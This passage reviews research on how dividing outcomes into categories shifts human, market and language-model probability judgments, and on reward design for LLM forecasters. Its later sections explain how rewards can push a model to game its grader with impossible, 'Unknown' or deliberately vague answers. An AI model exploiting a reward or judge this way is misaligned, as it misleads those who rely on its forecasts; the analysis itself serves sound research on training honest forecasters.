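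People who answered in percentages mostly didn't show the effect. Their average for the original ten questions was 67% without the extra options and 69% with them, which isn't a reliable difference. In a final experiment, 193 students were told to be as accurate as possible and then estimated their chances in raffles. Those who gave percentages at their own pace lowered their answers by an average of 3.8 points when weak players joined, which is the right direction. Those who had three seconds to look, and used a scale labeled only at the ends, with words, raised theirs by the equivalent of 4 points. So a number and some time to think can reverse the effect, but many people reading a warning on a phone will have a number without the time to think about it.

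Comay, Della Bella and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they asked people to pick the largest of two or three shapes (*The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions*). The third shape was so small that people chose it in only 7 of 11,751 trials, yet 72 of the 99 participants were more confident on average when it was there. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with up to three irrelevant shapes, but not when the researchers used the categorising task from Li and Ma.

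### Splitting up the danger itself

The office could also split the event it is warning about and leave the alternatives unchanged. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a finding that Karmarkar and Kupor reported from 13 experiments in 2023. In one scenario, all participants read that everyone has a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that a single species causes all of these infections, while others read a list of seven species that each infect about 8% of people. The second group thought the infection less likely.

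Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that most people's answers were close to the stated total, while a minority gave very low ones. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven percentages instead of adding them. The list made no detectable difference among participants who mentioned 58% in their explanations, but it lowered ratings by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect, among those who didn't. People may have invented some of these explanations afterwards, so the researchers also tried to prevent the mistake.

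Each experiment had about 400 people. The list lowered ratings by 0.70 standard deviations in the original format and by 0.23 with a pie chart. When people first solved a similar addition problem about car ownership, the effect disappeared. The effect was harder to remove in other scenarios. One listed 21 proteins through which a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system, with 2% to 8% for each, and never gave the total of 96%. The list lowered ratings by 1.39 standard deviations in that scenario, and by 0.87 with a pie chart. Another scenario stated a total risk of 86% and split it into two parts, 46% and 40%. The addition exercise roughly halved the effect in that case.

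These experiments are in some respects stronger evidence than the raffles. Ingendahl and colleagues registered their plans in advance, used larger samples of British and American adults, and were somewhat sceptical of the claim they were testing, which came from another team. They conclude that the effect is robust, though a few people's errors produce much of it.

Suppose the storm office publishes "2 to 3 m, 16%" and "over 3 m, 10%", with the lower bands listed separately. The harbour master should add the two figures to get 26%, but one who averages them gets 13%, which is below the 20% threshold, and leaves the port open. An office that wanted to sound reassuring could split the dangerous heights and merge the safe ones, and one that wanted to cause alarm could do the reverse. The mistake is easy to prevent if the office also prints the 26% total, although some of the people who misjudged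 the flea risk could see the total.

### Ranges, neighbouring risks and time windows

A forecaster that gives a range chooses how wide to make it. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, showed people forecasts from two imaginary teams. One team predicted that temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4 °C by 2099, and the other predicted a rise of 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The second range lies inside the first, so the first team is right whenever the second is.

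In an experiment with 302 people, most chose the wide range as "more certain to be correct", but most also chose the narrow one as conveying more certainty. On average, they rated the expertise of the team with the narrow temperature range at 3.8 and that of the other team at 2.8. The results for sea level were almost the same. The preferences were also the same in a further experiment with three ranges instead of two.

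Readers can be right to credit the narrow team with more expertise, because if both teams are equally sure of their ranges, the one with better models should be able to give a narrower range. But a forecaster can also narrow its range by accepting a greater chance of being wrong. With the same knowledge, the storm office could say "between 1 and 3 m" (40%) or "under 3 m" (90%). The climate forecasts came without probabilities, so these experiments don't show whether printing the 40% and 90% would stop readers from crediting the office with extra knowledge.

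The other risks listed in a bulletin can also affect how large a given risk seems. *Context dependency in risky decision making* (2021) asked people to judge how likely various towers were to explode. In the second study, people thought the same tower was more dangerous when the surrounding towers had a 20% risk than when they had a 46.7% risk. The effect was small, and the first study had not found it in likelihood judgments. If it carries over to weather bulletins, an office could make a one-in-four flood risk seem larger by listing it among less likely hazards.

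Choosing a different time window changes the probability. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the years are independent, it has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. The two figures describe the same risk, but a homeowner who looks only at the percentage would find the second much more alarming. The raffle, map and climate experiments all kept the period fixed, so they don't show how often people make that mistake.

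### Do the feelings change what people do?

Windschitl and Wells also tested an actual choice by offering 80 people, after an unrelated experiment, a place in one of two raffles, each with 25 places and a $20 prize. One sign-up sheet showed 15 different names, while on the other one person had taken seven of the 15 places shown. The chance of winning was one in 25 in both, but 65% of people chose the raffle without the dominant rival. Of those 52 people, 28 gave reasons that mentioned or strongly suggested a comparison with that rival. Of the 28 people who chose the other raffle, nine said that the chances were equal. The choice cost nothing, so even a faint preference could decide it, and the result doesn't show that anyone would have paid to avoid the rival.

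Hypothetical bets give a rough idea of how strong such preferences are. When Windschitl and Chambers asked people to imagine betting up to $5 on the favourites in their survey questions, the average bet was $3.36 without the implausible options and $3.77 with them, a reliable difference.

The experiments on regrouped alternatives come mainly from one group of researchers, and the participants were mostly students at American universities who imagined a situation for a few minutes. None had to act on a forecast, for example by boarding up a house, had followed the same forecaster for years, or was reading a forecast by an AI system. More experience might correct their intuitions, but it might also spread the effect to deliberate judgments. In *Likelihood judgment based on previously observed outcomes* (2002), people had to remember how often each outcome had occurred, and the way those occurrences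 were spread over the alternatives influenced more than their intuitive sense of certainty.

A written rule offers some protection against the effects of grouping. If the harbour master has to close the port whenever the chance of more than 2 m reaches 20%, a forecast of 26% requires closure, however the other bands affect people's sense of the risk. Residents deciding whether to leave seldom have such a rule.

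## Experiments on people and markets that assign the probabilities

In those experiments the forecaster supplied the probabilities, whereas in surveys, expert panels and betting markets an organiser lists the possible outcomes and other people say how likely each one is. If their answers depend on how the organiser divides up the outcomes, the organiser can raise or lower the resulting probabilities without stating any.

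### A car that won't start

Some of the earliest evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, used a tree of reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches included ignition faults, fuel faults, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three branches missing.

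People were quite insensitive to the omission. Leaving a fault out of a diagram doesn't make it rarer, so the second group should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems". Presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, but adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes left off a fault tree. People may not think of causes they can't see (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). Such trust isn't obviously a mistake, because if an experienced engineer leaves the battery off a diagram, a reader has some reason to think that batteries rarely fail.

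### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave such results a general form in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Ahn and Ergin's formula for a reader who weighs the events on a list extends this to longer lists. Support theory also assumes that an event described as a whole never has more support than its parts have in total when described separately, and often has less.

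Suppose "over 2 m" has support 3 and "under 2 m" has support 7, so a resident puts the chance of a surge over 2 m at 30%. If someone replaces "over 2 m" with "2 to 3 m" and "over 3 m", each with support 2, the resident's estimate rises to 4/11, or 36%. If someone instead splits "under 2 m" into two parts with supports 5 and 4, the estimate falls to 3/12, or 25%.

The probabilities people give the two answers to a yes-or-no question still add up to 100%, because both depend on the same two supports. But when people judge three or more outcomes one at a time, the total tends to exceed 100%, because they compare each outcome with one vague alternative that combines all the others. Tversky and Koehler found both patterns in experiments. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, as the mechanics did, than when they estimated probabilities.

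People's willingness to pay can follow the same pattern. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) describes an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance that covered hospitalisation for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason, although the second policy covers everything the first does.

### The pull towards equal shares

Support theory doesn't predict how much support a description will get. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests a more specific account, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their probabilities therefore depend on which categories are listed, an effect called partition dependence. This would explain the pruned fault tree result, because "all other problems" is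 one of four branches there and so starts at 25%, however many causes it covers.

In their first two studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias both with separate events and with continuous quantities such as prices or heights, which the person running the survey has to divide into intervals. In the next two, it shrank as people knew more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Their work includes helping other people assign probabilities, so knowing how to elicit probabilities evidently isn't enough to prevent the bias. Fox and Clemen also concluded that neither ambiguity, the greater availability of listed events, nor participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted could fully explain the results.

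Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu later wrote the idea as a weighted mix, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. If a list has $n$ categories and a person believes category $i$ has probability $p_i$, they report

$$r_i = w\cdot\frac{1}{n} + (1-w)\,p_i,$$

where $w$ is the weight on equal shares.

Suppose a harbour pilot agrees with the storm office that the chance of more than 2 m is 26%, and has a weight $w$ of 40% (an invented figure). Someone asks the pilot to assign a probability to each height on a list, then adds up the probabilities for those over 2 m.

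| List of heights | Equal share for over 2 m | Pilot's answer for over 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 m, 2 to 3 m, over 3 m | 2/3 | 42.3% |
| Under 2 m, over 2 m | 1/2 | 35.6% |
| Under 1 m, 1 to 2 m, over 2 m | 1/3 | 28.9% |
| Ten 20 cm bands up to 2 m, then over 2 m | 1/11 | 19.2% |

A harbour master who closes the port at a probability of 20% and relies on the pilot would close it after any of the first three lists but leave it open after the fourth. All four lists have a boundary at 2 m, which was enough to protect a harbour master who received probabilities that were already assigned.

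The model also provides a partial remedy, which is to subtract one answer on a two-category list from another. The equal share is one half on every such list, so it cancels. Asked separately about 1 m, 2 m and 3 m, the pilot says 50%, 35.6% and 26%. The gaps are 14.4 and 9.6 points, a ratio of three to two, the same as the ratio between the pilot's real beliefs about the two middle bands (24% and 16%). To find $w$ as well, the analyst needs an answer from a list of a different length.

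Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model experts who answer surveys online or in a workbook, where anchoring on earlier answers must also be corrected. Letting people express their ignorance doesn't remove the bias towards equal shares. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability and still showed this bias, even though someone who knew nothing could honestly have answered "between 0 and 100%".

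### Repeating the 2003 experiments

An organiser can suggest a different set of categories just by rewording the question. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich used two wordings of the same question. One asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and the other asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two cases, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. People gave higher probabilities when they saw the first wording.

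The original studies were small, with 42 to 144 people each. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies online with 603 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. The effect sizes below are the difference between the two groups divided by the spread of individual answers.

| Event | Equal shares under the two wordings | Average answers | Effect in 2003 | Effect in the replication |
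| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM is the day's best stock in the Dow Jones index | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

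(The 2003 figure for the first three events pools them, since the original article didn't separate them.)

The weather and job results replicated. The weekday question is especially useful because the seven-way wording raises the equal share there, and the answers rose with it. The lacrosse result is weaker because a test based on the ranking of answers found a difference but a test of the averages didn't. Neither test found a difference for the stock question. Most effects were between a quarter and a little over half of their original size, but the job offer effect was about 85% of its original size.

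The choice experiment also failed to replicate. People could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM outperformed the other 29 stocks in the index. In the 2003 original, which used General Motors as the stock, 23% took the gamble under the two-way wording and 11% under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference small enough to be chance and in the opposite direction from the original. This result matters for steering because the experiment was the only repeated study in which people made a decision instead of stating a number. However, the original paid some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed fee.

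Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. They decided after seeing the data that two out of three events were enough to count the first study as a success. Each person answered every question, which may have weakened the effect. Among people who saw the stock question first, the averages were 21.9% and 13.9%, while the rest showed no detectable difference. Ding and Feldman conclude that order probably mattered very little. However, the smaller group's result is too imprecise to rule out a real effect, and estimating several other probabilities may well change how people think about the next one.

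They also asked everyone for the probability that each event would *not* happen. In nine of the ten combinations of event and wording, the two probabilities added up to about 100%. The wording changed people's estimates, but the estimates within each wording were still consistent, so an organiser who checks only that they add up won't notice the bias.

### How strong the pull is

The averages in the table give a rough value for $w$. If both groups have the same beliefs and the same $w$, the difference between their answers is $w$ times the difference between the equal shares. This puts $w$ at about 4% for the stock, 8% for lacrosse, 15% for Sunday, 31% for the job offer and 47% for the weekday question, so no single weight fits all five. Both groups also gave IBM nearly a one-in-five chance of beating 29 rivals, which was far too optimistic for some reason other than the wording.

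Suleymanov's model uses a different formula for the pull, and runs into a similar problem. It describes someone who wants to report something close to their real belief but also prefers to be noncommittal. Given a list of events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ and beliefs $\pi$, they choose the report $\mu$ that minimises

$$\lambda\, D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) - (1-\lambda)\,H(\mu),$$

where the first term penalises distance from the belief, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the second rewards entropy, which is highest when every category has an equal share. The solution is

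$$\mu(E_i) = \frac{\pi(E_i)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi(E_j)^{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ the person reports their beliefs exactly, and with $\lambda=0$ they give the same probability to every category. This is support theory with $\pi(E)^\lambda$ as the support. With $\lambda=0.5$, someone who shares the storm office's beliefs and judges each of the four bands as a separate yes-or-no question would say 50%, 36%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 141%.

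The two formulas differ most for very unlikely events. For a belief of one in 10,000 and a two-category list, the weighted mix with $w=40\%$ gives 20%, which is far too high, while the entropy model with $\lambda=0.5$ gives 1%. Someone using the mix has to assume that the weight shrinks when people are sure, as it did when people knew more about the subject in Fox and Clemen's studies.

Suleymanov tested the entropy model on an earlier experiment about coin flips, where one can calculate the correct probabilities. A single $\lambda$ improved the fit overall, but for some ways of grouping the outcomes it did worse than assuming no bias. The model fitted much better when $\lambda$ could vary with the grouping. Suleymanov suggests that people may be confident about a broad category but unsure how to divide it.

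An analyst could use the model to infer people's true beliefs from their biased answers. Suleymanov points out that a firm could also use it to design products that people will overvalue, such as the disease-or-accident policy.

### Why trading doesn't cancel the bias

In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. A claim that costs $6.50 and pays $10 implies a probability of 65%. Economists often expect such prices to be more accurate than individual judgments, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading against it.

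Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four settings. These included a two-hour laboratory market and a several-week experiment on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, one group of traders could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11 games, while another had a single claim covering 4 to 11. The first group's two prices added up to more than the second group's single price.

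The researchers controlled the intervals in both experiments, so the result can't be due to a bank or racetrack choosing categories to fit its expectations. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, since traders in the sports experiment had weeks to think and could follow the games. But the participants were volunteers in markets that researchers had set up, and professionals might have done better.

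The third study therefore examined 153 markets in which Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs let clients trade on economic statistics before their release. The traders were well informed and worked at major financial institutions, yet their prices were also consistent with a pull towards equal shares. The fourth study used 6.3 million horse starts from 1992 to 2001 and found that bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. With that many starts, chance is an unlikely explanation. An equal share is 20% in a race of five and 9% in a race of eleven, so a pull towards equal shares would raise the estimate for a horse with a 5% chance more in the smaller race.

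Nobody randomly assigned the intervals or the number of horses in these two field studies. Races with few runners may differ from other races, and bettors are known to overrate long shots anyway. The researchers accept that a specialised theory could explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains all four. That is a good argument for partition dependence as the simplest explanation, but each field result could still have a different cause.

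Traders in the experiment couldn't arbitrage the bias away because each group traded only its own claims. As a hypothetical example, suppose the claims on 4 to 7 and 8 to 11 games cost $3 and $2.50, and the claim on 4 to 11 costs $4.50. Anyone who could sell the first two and buy the third would make a dollar whatever happened. Within one group's list, arbitrage forces the prices to add up to the full payout, but biased prices can add up to that too.

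A trader who sees only one list has to bet on their own opinion and may lose. That opinion may also have started from the same equal shares. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets*, which didn't study partitions, found that prices formed early from traders' initial beliefs and then stayed fairly constant. The market remained overpriced even though half of the participants realised this. A racetrack also keeps part of every bet, so a small mispricing there isn't worth exploiting.

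Expertise with odds doesn't seem to eliminate partition dependence either. Suleymanov cites a 1996 study of options traders, whose choices fit the standard theory of rational choice when they knew the probabilities but showed partition dependence when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

### Choosing how precise to be

People who choose their own categories, instead of using an organiser's, have to decide how precise to be, and their audience tends to reward precision. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates that others had supposedly given for quantities such as the number of United Nations members in 1987. When told that the answer was 159, 90% preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the second range contains it.

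Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure error by dividing the distance from the middle of the range to the truth by the width of the range, which gives 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 0.06 for the wide one. People accepted the larger error to get a more informative answer. The two midpoints were also about equally far from the truth (14 and 16), which makes the preference less surprising.

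Their next paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), had people produce the ranges. In one study, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions and chose for each how precise to be, for example whether to name a century, a decade or an exact year. At every level of precision except the one that covered all possible answers, their ranges contained the truth between 37% and 56% of the time. If they had always used the finest scale, they would have been right only 5% of the time. The students evidently gave narrower ranges when they knew more, so a listener could learn something about how much they knew from the width alone.

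A second group gave ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 43% of the time, and weren't significantly wider than those from people without that target. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use width to indicate roughly how large an error to expect, whatever percentage the researcher asks for. They also note that listeners reward an informative answer immediately, but can't reward an accurate one until they learn the truth.

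Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people deliberately adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy and informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that this breaks down when people know little. A range wide enough for them to be confident in would be embarrassingly uninformative, so they often give a narrower one that they don't really believe. When they can answer "don't know", they may do that instead.

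### Tests on language models

AI systems that assign probabilities to outcomes someone else has listed are also sensitive to how the list is divided, though not always in the same way as people. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that look at an image and give a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. In one example, a model gave 98% to the correct answer, that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave the merged option only 31%.

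Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave each one 11.5 points less on average than the sum of its parts. For the largest model, which has about thirty times as many parameters, the gap was 5.4 points. A pull towards equal shares can't explain the guitar example. Merging left two options, so the equal share was 50%. No mix of 50% with a belief of 98% or more can produce 31%. For the smallest model, an average of the parts predicted the strength of a merged option better than their sum did. This is similar to how people averaged the risks of flea species instead of adding them.

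Training on correct answers raised that model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but left a gap of 12.3 points. Noh and colleagues then trained it on regrouped versions of each question, with target probabilities that always added up correctly. Its overall inconsistency between groupings fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points, with no loss of accuracy.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested support theory's predictions on text. They gave two systems 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked about each label separately. Support theory predicts that people's probabilities will total more than 1 in this case. Those from Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, totaled 1.14 on average. Those from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, totaled 0.71 when the researchers read them from its first word. The theory also predicts that people will rate "either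 A or B" as more likely than "not C" because it spells out the parts, but neither system did so.

Equal shares account for some of Jev's answers. A yes-or-no question has an equal share of one half, while each label is correct a third of the time, so a weight of 28% on one half would produce the total of 1.14. It would also make answers to "either A or B" about 4.7 points too low, close to the actual shortfall of 4.3. But it would make answers to "not C" too low by the same amount, and Jev's were 0.7 points too high. Qwen's answers were too low for all three kinds of question, which no weight on one half could produce.

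In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given longer lists shifted probability towards the options near the top instead of spreading it evenly. But a prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, tells the model to avoid "a reflexive uniform split" on multiple-choice questions, so its designers seem to regard equal shares as a risk. An organiser who wanted to influence an AI forecaster's probabilities would have to find out which of these habits it has.

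### When the forecaster's own probabilities are consistent

A forecaster without these biases would give 26% for "over 2 m" on every list, but it could still write lists for people who have them. If the storm office polled a hundred harbour pilots like the one above and published their average, it could get 42% or 19% depending on the list it gave them, and report the result accurately. Checking the office's own probabilities for consistency would not reveal this, because the office never states them.

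The same method might work within a forecast that contains numbers. An office that gives a probability only for a surge of more than 1 m can get the port closed by splitting "over 2 m" into separate categories for a harbour master who had never pictured the highest surges. The split could also sway a harbour master who had thought of every height but leans towards giving each category an equal probability, because each extra category above 2 m raises the total share those heights would get from an equal division.

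None of these experiments tested the arrangement in which the forecaster gives a probability for the whole and only names the parts, and none told participants that whoever wrote the list wanted a particular answer. If told this, people might resist the list's influence, or they might reason, like the reader who trusts the engineer's diagram, that a well-informed forecaster wouldn't list a category unless it mattered.

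## Language models that name their own outcomes

Pollsters and market organisers need a list of outcomes before anyone can assign probabilities to them, but a language model can forecast without one. Given a question in ordinary words, it can generate an answer and a probability that the answer is right, which together make a free-form forecast.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model on such questions. One of their examples asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives one name and a probability. Once the outcome is known, a second language model, the judge, decides whether that name means the same thing as the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. The judge should treat "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton", for instance, as the same answer.

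Most forecasting benchmarks give the model the possible outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) takes all of its outcomes from prediction markets. Its 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, and the model supplies only probabilities. Chandak and colleagues wanted models to name their own outcomes because a list leaves out whatever its author failed to imagine, and because a model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question is still right about half the time, which makes training noisy.

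A model that writes its own answer also chooses the event its probability refers to, which is that the judge will accept the answer. What the event covers therefore depends on both the answer and the judge.

### Why the reward needs a point for being right

Let $p$ be the chance that the judge accepts the answer and $q$ the confidence the model states. If the reward is minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward is $-p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$, as it was for the storm office. When the model honestly states $q = p$, this becomes $-p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model asked for the capital of France therefore gets the same reward for "Atlantis" at 0% as for "Paris" at 100%. On a hard question, "Atlantis" at 0% is the better choice, since a most likely answer with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of −0.24. The storm office couldn't choose an impossible answer like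 this, because it had to pick from the heights a surge could reach.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding one point for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model still does best by reporting $q = p$, and its expected score is now $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

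One point is also the smallest bonus that always works. With half a point, the honest reward is $p^2 - p/2$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and 50%, so "Atlantis" would still earn more than the 40% favourite.

The log score fails even with the full point. An honest model then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong. An answer needs roughly a 65% chance to earn more than 0. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but can't bring it to zero, because the log penalty for very unlikely answers exceeds any fixed multiple of $p$. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough bonus removes the advantage of certainly wrong answers under any bounded proper scoring rule, but the log score is unbounded. In practice, people who train models often limit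 how extreme probabilities can be. If probabilities are kept between 0.1% and 99.9%, a bonus of seven points would be enough.

None of this counts against the log score when someone else picks the event. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used that cut-off when training copies of one model with five strictly proper rules, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. On 965 further questions, the copy trained on the log score had the smallest calibration error, 0.043 compared with 0.110 before training. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. The five rules all have the same ideal report, yet the copies' average output length ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens (word fragments). With only one training run per rule in the main comparison, some of these differences may be luck. Still, knowing which report maximises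 a score evidently isn't enough to predict everything about a model trained on it.

### What the judge will accept

The correctness point makes the model prefer likely answers, and vague answers are likelier than specific ones. Suppose the question is where next year's trade talks will take place, and the judge accepts any true answer. (The chances are invented.)

| Answer | Chance it is true | Brier alone | Brier plus a point | Log plus a point |
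| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Atlantis" | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Berlin" | 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| "Germany" | 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| "An EU country" | 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| "Somewhere" | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The theorem of Damani and colleagues holds here, so the model should give the answer most likely to succeed, which is "somewhere". The reward includes no penalty for vagueness like Levi's, so only the question or the judge can keep the answers specific. If the question requires the name of a country and the judge enforces this, the answers in the last two rows earn nothing.

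A vague answer can beat a specific one even if the judge isn't very lenient. Suppose the judge accepts "an EU country" only a fraction $s$ of the time when that answer is true. Its chance of success is then $0.8s$, which beats the 40% for "Germany" whenever $s$ is above one half. On harder questions, the acceptance rate can be much lower. When Chandak and colleagues asked their model what name the next pope would take, it said "Pius" with a probability of 10% (the answer was Leo XIV). If "a traditional name" was 95% likely to be true, it would have been the better answer with any judge that accepted it more than about one time in ten.

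An unreliable judge also changes what the stated confidence means. If the judge accepts "an EU country" only half the time when it is true, a model that puts the chance of an EU venue at 80% should report 40%. Its answers at 40% would be marked right 40% of the time, so the model would pass a calibration test. But a reader who took 40% as the chance of an EU venue would have half the model's actual estimate.

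Overly strict matching has a similar effect on specific answers. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to Hinton winning a prize, and there is a 10% chance that the stored answer includes his middle name. Under exact string matching, the model should report 72%, because it is forecasting how the name will be written as well as who will win.

Under the Brier penalty alone, the storm office could expect the same score from announcing "exceeds 3 m" as from announcing "stays under 3 m". With the correctness point added, an honest office expects 0.01 from the warning and 0.81 from the all-clear. Training a model on this reward would favor reassuring answers to open questions about the storm, just because disasters are usually unlikely.

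### Training with exact matching

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions with known answers, not forecasts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and the better-rewarded attempts become more likely. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two different paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed, a third with only one and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

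| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| A point for a correct answer | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| The point plus the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 |

The calibration error is calculated by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups given more weight. A model that always claimed to be certain and was right 63% of the time would score 0.37, the value in the middle row. The other scores for the model in that row are consistent with this pattern, since its confidence did no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

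Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with it was slightly more accurate than the one trained without it (56.2% versus 53.9%) and much better calibrated (0.21 versus 0.46). Training a separate model just to estimate confidence reduced the HotpotQA error to 0.07, but this requires running two large models.

These results support the half of the theorem that concerns honest confidence. They can't show whether a model would start giving vague answers, because the grading required an exact string match. "An EU country" is marked wrong when the stored answer is "Germany", so vague answers brought no advantage.

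### An eight-billion-parameter forecaster

Chandak and colleagues did use a judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, on news questions and called the result OpenForecaster8B. For each question, the model could read up to five excerpts from news articles, all published at least a month before the question was due to be settled.

They compared three rewards. The first gives one point for a correct answer. The second, which they call the Brier score, already includes that point. It gives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, so an honest model again expects $p^2$. They derive it from the ordinary Brier score by assigning zero probability to every answer the model didn't name. They concede that this is "technically incorrect", since the model may have other guesses in mind, and that it would ideally report them all. The third reward, their own, adds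 another point for a correct answer, so an honest model expects $p + p^2$.

In theory the last two rewards both favour the likeliest answer, but they produced different behaviour in training. The model trained on $p^2$ answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples. With the extra point, that share fell to about 4%, accuracy went up, and the Brier score on the validation questions was just as good.

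Chandak and colleagues think the plain Brier reward gives too weak a signal on hard questions, and the algebra suggests why. Answering "Unknown" at zero confidence always earns 0. A guess that has probability $p$ of being correct and is stated with confidence $q$ earns $p^2-(q-p)^2$ on average, which is negative once $q$ is more than twice $p$. If $p$ is 5%, the guess earns at most 0.0025, when $q$ is also 5%, and a model that states 12% would do better to answer "Unknown". With the extra point, the same guess has a positive expected reward until the stated confidence reaches about 28%.

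This result shows that changing the reward formula can change what a model names as well as the number it attaches. The judge would always reject the empty answer here, whereas it might accept a vague one, but in both cases the reward affects what the model names.

The model rewarded only for correctness gave the worst probabilities. Its Brier score was below zero, and it could have scored zero by answering "Unknown" every time.

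Training on questions with preset outcomes didn't help the model much with naming outcomes itself. In a smaller comparison, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised its free-form Brier score only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 free-form questions raised it to 0.086. Free-form training didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final version was trained on both kinds.

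The final test had 302 questions settled between May and August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that weren't in the training set. OpenForecaster8B answered 33% of them correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size, though some of the larger models were more accurate. Its performance declined gradually from May to August, as expected for events further in the future.

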